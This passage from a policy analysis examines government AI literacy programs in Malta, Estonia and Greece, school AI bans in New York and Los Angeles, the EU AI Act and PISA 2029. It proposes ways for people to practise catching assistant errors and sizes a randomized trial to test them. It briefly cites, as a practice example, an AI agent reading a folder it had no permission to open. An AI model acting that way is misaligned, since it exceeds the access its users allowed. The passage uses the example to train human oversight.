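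The public can't tell what the subscriptions cost. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information. At the list price of $20 a month in *Malta Introduces Free AI Courses and Subscriptions*, 32,000 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year. The actual cost is probably lower, since some people chose Microsoft's product and governments can usually negotiate a discount.

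Other governments have chosen different mixtures of access and training. Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's AiNative program teaches AI skills to citizens, residents and government employees (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills*, 2026).

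### Schools that teach with AI and schools that restrict it

Estonia's AI Leap began in 2025 with a learning app for students, training for teachers and a study of whether these work. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu helped build the app, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The program is voluntary, but it covered 20,000 students and 99% of upper secondary schools in its first year, its chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout* reports a first-year budget of €3.2 million, which is about €160 per student.

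The first year's results mostly cover use and satisfaction. OpenAI published some of them in a November 2026 report on its work with governments. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, summarises that report and compares it with the original sources. Of 828 teachers surveyed, 794 had used AI at work, and those who estimated the time it saved them put it at an average of 1.8 hours a week. The student app did less well, scoring 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, who were on balance unlikely to recommend it.

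OpenAI warns in its report that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and the report contains no measured learning outcomes. AI Leap is waiting for an impact study before it brings the app to primary schools. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and a research group at Stanford have built tools for following students over time. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time*, the tools cover interactions, engagement, "cognitive growth" and how well AI use fits good teaching. These tools could show whether students learn more mathematics with AI, but students could do so without getting better at noticing when the app is wrong.

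Greece has concentrated on rules. In May 2026, two ministries issued requirements for secondary schools. According to the Korean summary, these make participation voluntary and put trained teachers in charge. They call for clear rules on tests and assignments, a privacy assessment before a school starts, and an AI coordinator in each school. They forbid fully automated grading and the profiling of students or teachers. These protections are sensible, but a school could meet all of them without finding out whether its students can spot a wrong answer.

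In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. A ban may protect the practice students need to learn to read, write and calculate, which are skills they will need later to check an assistant's work. But it doesn't teach them how to check that work, and schools have little control over what students use at home.

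Many students already use AI for schoolwork without being taught how. In a survey of 5,000 teenagers in ten European countries that OpenAI's report cites, 79% had used AI for homework and 47% had received guidance on how to do so. The Korean summary also gives the survey's finding that 36% of students without a teacher's guidance had AI do their assignments for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Schools that give guidance may differ in other ways, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

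A single plan can combine restrictions for younger children with lessons for older ones. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) recommends that students develop skills first without generative AI, then with educational versions of it, and then with general-purpose tools. New York's ban would fit that order if its high schools later taught students how to check AI.

### Legal duties and international tests

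Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work to try to make sure that their staff know enough about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage organisations to train their staff. Neither version covers people who use a chatbot at home or requires employers to test whether their staff can find errors.

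An international test may come closer to measuring that ability. The OECD plans to include media and AI literacy in its 2029 round of PISA, the tests it gives to 15-year-olds in many countries. Students are to work in a simulated online environment that includes generative AI tools, and part of the test is judging whether content is credible. But the results can't appear before 2030, and they will compare students at only one point in time. If heavy users do badly, AI use could have weakened their judgment, or weaker students could use AI more. Existing PISA data already have this problem. Students who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, but the OECD's Andreas Schleicher cautions that this doesn't show that chatbots were the cause.

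| Program or rule | What it provides | What it measures | Does it measure error detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | A course, then a subscription | Completion, quiz answers, profiles on five dimensions | Not specifically |
| Estonia | An app and teacher training | Use and satisfaction, with an impact study to come | Not in the results so far |
| Greece | Rules for schools | Whether schools meet the requirements | No |
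| New York and Los Angeles | Limits on student use | – | No |
| EU AI Act | Training for staff | No test required | No |
| PISA 2029 | A test of 15-year-olds | Media and AI literacy, including judging content | Partly |

Governments can use some existing tests. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026), a paper on AI literacy in universities, cites a review of 16 scales and names SAIL4ALL, a 56-question test for the general population that scores performance. Scored questions matter because *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports that people's ratings of their own AI literacy poorly match their results on objective tests. But even these tests consist mostly of questions about AI, while a test of oversight would have to show people an assistant's actual answers and have them identify which are wrong.

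### The parts of a serious program

Schools already teach much of the subject knowledge that people need to check an AI's answers, so the main task is to protect the time students spend working without AI and to keep some exams free of it. This takes few extra hours, but teachers have to redesign homework that an assistant can now do.

People would need regular practice judging answers with known errors, with feedback on how they did. A two-hour course could introduce this. Suppose they then do one 20-minute session a month, judging 20 short answers of which four are wrong, and find out at once how they did. In a year they would practice for four hours and see 48 errors. The chatbot user in the earlier example noticed six or seven errors in a year of ordinary use. The errors should also vary, because practice on one kind may not help with another. One session might use invented references,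 the next a missing safety warning, and a third an agent that reads a folder it had no permission to open.

AI products can make their results easier to check. An assistant can show the exact passage that supports each claim, run tests on its code, and let users preview and undo an agent's actions. These features help people find a larger share of errors or check faster, so checking is worthwhile more often. Governments can demand them when they buy subscriptions, because a country that buys 32,000 accounts has more influence over a company than any single user.

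*Public reporting of errors.* If users can report a wrong answer to a public body that investigates it and publishes the result, everyone can learn from an error that one person noticed. Each report should include the product and subject, because users may not be able to tell which products are reliable. People don't report mistakes they miss, so the public body would also need to test random samples of answers to estimate the error rate.

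Many countries already have specialists in pharmacies, tax offices and advice centres who could check high-stakes AI answers. A program would pay for the extra work and teach users when to ask for a check.

Testing people every year without AI assistance would show whether the population was getting better or worse at finding errors, though not why. Not everyone would have to take the test, because a random sample of 2,000 people would give an average score with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations.

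Some invented but plausible figures illustrate what this would require. Suppose 100,000 users each ask ten questions a week, 2% of the answers are wrong, users report one in a thousand of the wrong answers, and one question in a thousand goes to a specialist.

| Part of the program | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Practice by users | 4 hours each | 400,000 |
| Preparing practice answers | 240 answers, 2 hours each | 480 |
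| Investigating reported errors | About 1,000 reports, 2 hours each | 2,000 |
| Specialist review | 52,000 questions, 15 minutes each | 13,000 |
| Annual test | 2,000 people, 1 hour each | 2,000 |

Users' own time is over 95% of the total. Specialist review would take about eight full-time staff, and the test and error reports together fewer than three. A government unsure whether the practice is worth 400,000 hours could therefore start with the test and error reports and use them to decide who needs the practice most.

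### Who takes part

A voluntary program tends to reach people who are already interested. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five upper secondary schools in AI Leap. The biggest surprise was how much the schools differed. At some, people didn't even know how to create an account. Seychell acknowledges that Malta's data show less about people who stop halfway through the course, and almost nothing about those who never start.

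A course that works can therefore widen the gap between groups. Suppose it raises the share of errors its students catch by 10 percentage points, and 20% of graduates take it but only 4% of non-graduates. Graduates then gain 2 points on average and non-graduates 0.4, so the gap grows by 1.6 points.

Malta has tried to reach older residents by training people their own age to sit with learners in parish churches and take them through the course. This costs more per person than a website, but it may reach people who would otherwise get no help. Schools and workplaces can avoid much of the problem by teaching during normal hours. The subscriptions create a further inequality when they expire. Malta's licence lasts 12 months, the authority has no obligation to renew it, and the government hasn't decided whether to pay for a second year.

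### What the suppliers influence

Companies that sell AI also help governments teach people about it and study the results. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* offers governments training, certifications based on ChatGPT and joint research on learning outcomes. A supplier knows its product well and can provide data that outsiders can't get. But it has a commercial interest in more use, and good judgment includes knowing when not to use the product. When OpenAI (2026) announced its agreement with Malta, the head of its program for countries praised the initiative as one that would "speed AI adoption".

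Malta reduced this conflict by having a university write the course, which Seychell calls "vendor-agnostic". But a neutral course that avoids comparing products leaves out differences that can be large, as they were in the test of voting questions. An independent body could publish comparisons like that one, and teachers could use real errors from each product for practice.

Estonia commissioned an outside review of its program from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which carried it out between January and June 2026. The review, which AI Leap has published in summary, identifies 12 risks. One is that an app controlled by a foreign supplier could convey values that conflict with Estonia's, and another is that the supplier could raise its prices once schools depend on it. The review doesn't estimate how likely each risk is.

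OpenAI's own report recommends independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto. Governments could require these evaluations in their contracts, along with a right to publish the results and the contract's terms. Malta has kept its contract terms secret, so the public can't know whether they include anything similar.

### Skills that go out of date

A course that is accurate when people take it can be wrong a year later. Malta's videos use AI-generated presenters partly because the program can remake them within hours when the technology changes. That helps people who take the course later but not the 32,000 who have already finished it. If Malta pays for a second year of subscriptions, it could ask people to pass a short test on current models' errors before they renew. The subscription would then encourage people to update their skills as well as acquire them.

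A sensible course would spend most of its time on habits, such as looking for a source outside the chatbot, because they stay useful longer than a list of a model's weak spots. The course could provide the list separately so that teachers can update it every few months.

### A trial that could answer the question

To find out whether access teaches oversight, a government could randomly assign schools or towns to four groups:

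| Group | What people get |
|---|---|
| No offer | Nothing until the trial ends |
| Access alone | A paid subscription |
| Access and a course | The subscription and four hours of lessons about AI |
| Access and practice | The subscription and four hours of practice on planted errors, with feedback |

Comparing the first two groups would test the effect of access, and comparing the second and third would test the effect of the course. The last two spend the same amount of time, so a difference between them would come from how people use that time. Assigning whole schools or towns to each group makes it harder for people in one group to pass their lessons on to another.

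Researchers would have to recruit participants before assigning the groups. Only about 6% of Malta's population finished the course in its first six months. If a course improved error detection by 0.2 standard deviations among people who finished it, and 6% of a town did, the town's average would rise by only 0.012 standard deviations. A trial would need about 109,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, even before allowing for differences between towns.

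Everyone would take a test at the start, after six months and after a year. It could have three parts:

1. People judge 60 new answers from an assistant, 12 of them wrong, without knowing how many errors there are. They accept or reject each answer, point to any mistake they find, and give the probability that the answer is right.
2. They solve new problems on the same subjects without AI.
3. They read the record of an agent's work and mark any step that they would have stopped.

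The first part gives the share of wrong answers that people reject, the share of right answers they reject, and a Brier score for their confidence. Making 20% of the answers wrong is a compromise, because a lower rate would be closer to everyday use but leave too few errors to measure.

The trial would also need to check whether people's skills go out of date as models change. At the one-year test, half the answers could come from the model people used at the start and half from the newest one. People who still catch the old model's errors but miss the new model's have outdated skills. People who miss both have forgotten what they learned, or never learned it. The two sets of answers would need to be equally difficult, which researchers could check by giving both to people who weren't in the trial. Trattner recommends keeping records of the model versions and their outputs, which would make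 this comparison possible.

The number of questions matters too. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) used a ten-question test with a reliability of 0.63, meaning that about 37% of the variation in scores was noise. With such a test, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would show up as about 0.16, and a trial would need nearly 60% more people. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

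new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Tripling the number of questions would raise the test's reliability from 0.63 to 0.84, and the trial would then need only about 20% more people than with a perfectly reliable test.

Some participants won't come back after a year. If 80% do, Trattner's arithmetic implies recruiting 25% more people than the test requires. Those who leave may differ from those who stay, particularly if a dull course drives out the people who weren't learning from it. The researchers should therefore report how many people left each group, and how much the conclusion would change if those people had done badly. They should also supervise the test in person, since people at home could ask a chatbot for the answers.

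### Why it is hard to test access now

Like a lottery for chatbot accounts, this trial would have the problem that most people already have access. Suppose 60% of the comparison group use chatbots, and a free subscription raises use to 90% in the other group. If the subscription affects only people who start using a chatbot because of it, the measured difference between the groups would be 30% of the effect on those people. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as a difference of 0.06.

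Assigning whole towns makes the trial larger still, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If researchers test 50 people in each town and 5% of the variation in scores is between towns, they need 3.45 times (1 + 49 × 0.05) as many people as if they had assigned each person separately. The table applies this to three comparisons, assuming each would improve error detection by 0.2 standard deviations among the people whose behaviour it changes.

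| Comparison | Share of people whose behaviour changes | Measured difference | People tested per group | Towns or schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access against no offer | 30% | 0.06 | 15,000 | 300 |
| Voluntary course against access alone | 64% | 0.13 | 3,300 | 66 |
| Practice in lesson time against access alone | 95% | 0.19 | 1,500 | 30 |

The 64% is the share of Maltese applicants who had finished the course by November. A trial of access would need more than four times as many towns as a trial of the course, and ten times as many as a trial of practice in schools. Malta has 68 local councils, too few to run the access trial alone. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce the number of towns each trial needs, but access would still be the hardest to test.

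It may already be too late to test the effect of free AI accounts on students, because so many already use AI. A survey reported in Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* found that over 91% of students in Malta use it every week. In Estonia, 90% of upper secondary students had used it for their studies by early 2024, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). If a free account raised regular use from 91% to 96%, an effect of regular use of 0.2 standard deviations would produce a difference of only 0.01 between the groups. Detecting that difference would require about 157,000 students in each group, even without the adjustment for schools.

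People whom an offer persuades to start using AI had years to try a free chatbot and didn't. They may be older, less interested or more wary than existing users, so what they learn may not apply to anyone else. A paid subscription might also lead existing users to do more with AI. The measured difference would then combine what beginners learn from starting with what experienced users learn from a better product.

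Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen users to stop using chatbots for several months and compare them with people who keep using them. This would work where nearly everyone already uses AI, but it would measure something slightly different, because people who stop keep what they have already learned. Heavy users might also refuse to take part, or cheat.

Governments still expanding their programs could learn more by deciding at random who goes first. If more than 100,000 young people want one of Malaysia's subscriptions, a lottery would choose among them fairly and create a comparison group at almost no cost. Estonia had a similar chance with its vocational schools, which AI Leap reached in the autumn of 2026. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports that Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, knew of no vocational school that hadn't asked to join.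 Schools for younger pupils are still waiting, so Estonia could draw lots to decide which start first, and then which of those also get practice spotting planted errors. Even there, comparing pupils with and without access through the program would be a weak test of having no AI at all, because Visak says these pupils already use AI on a massive scale.
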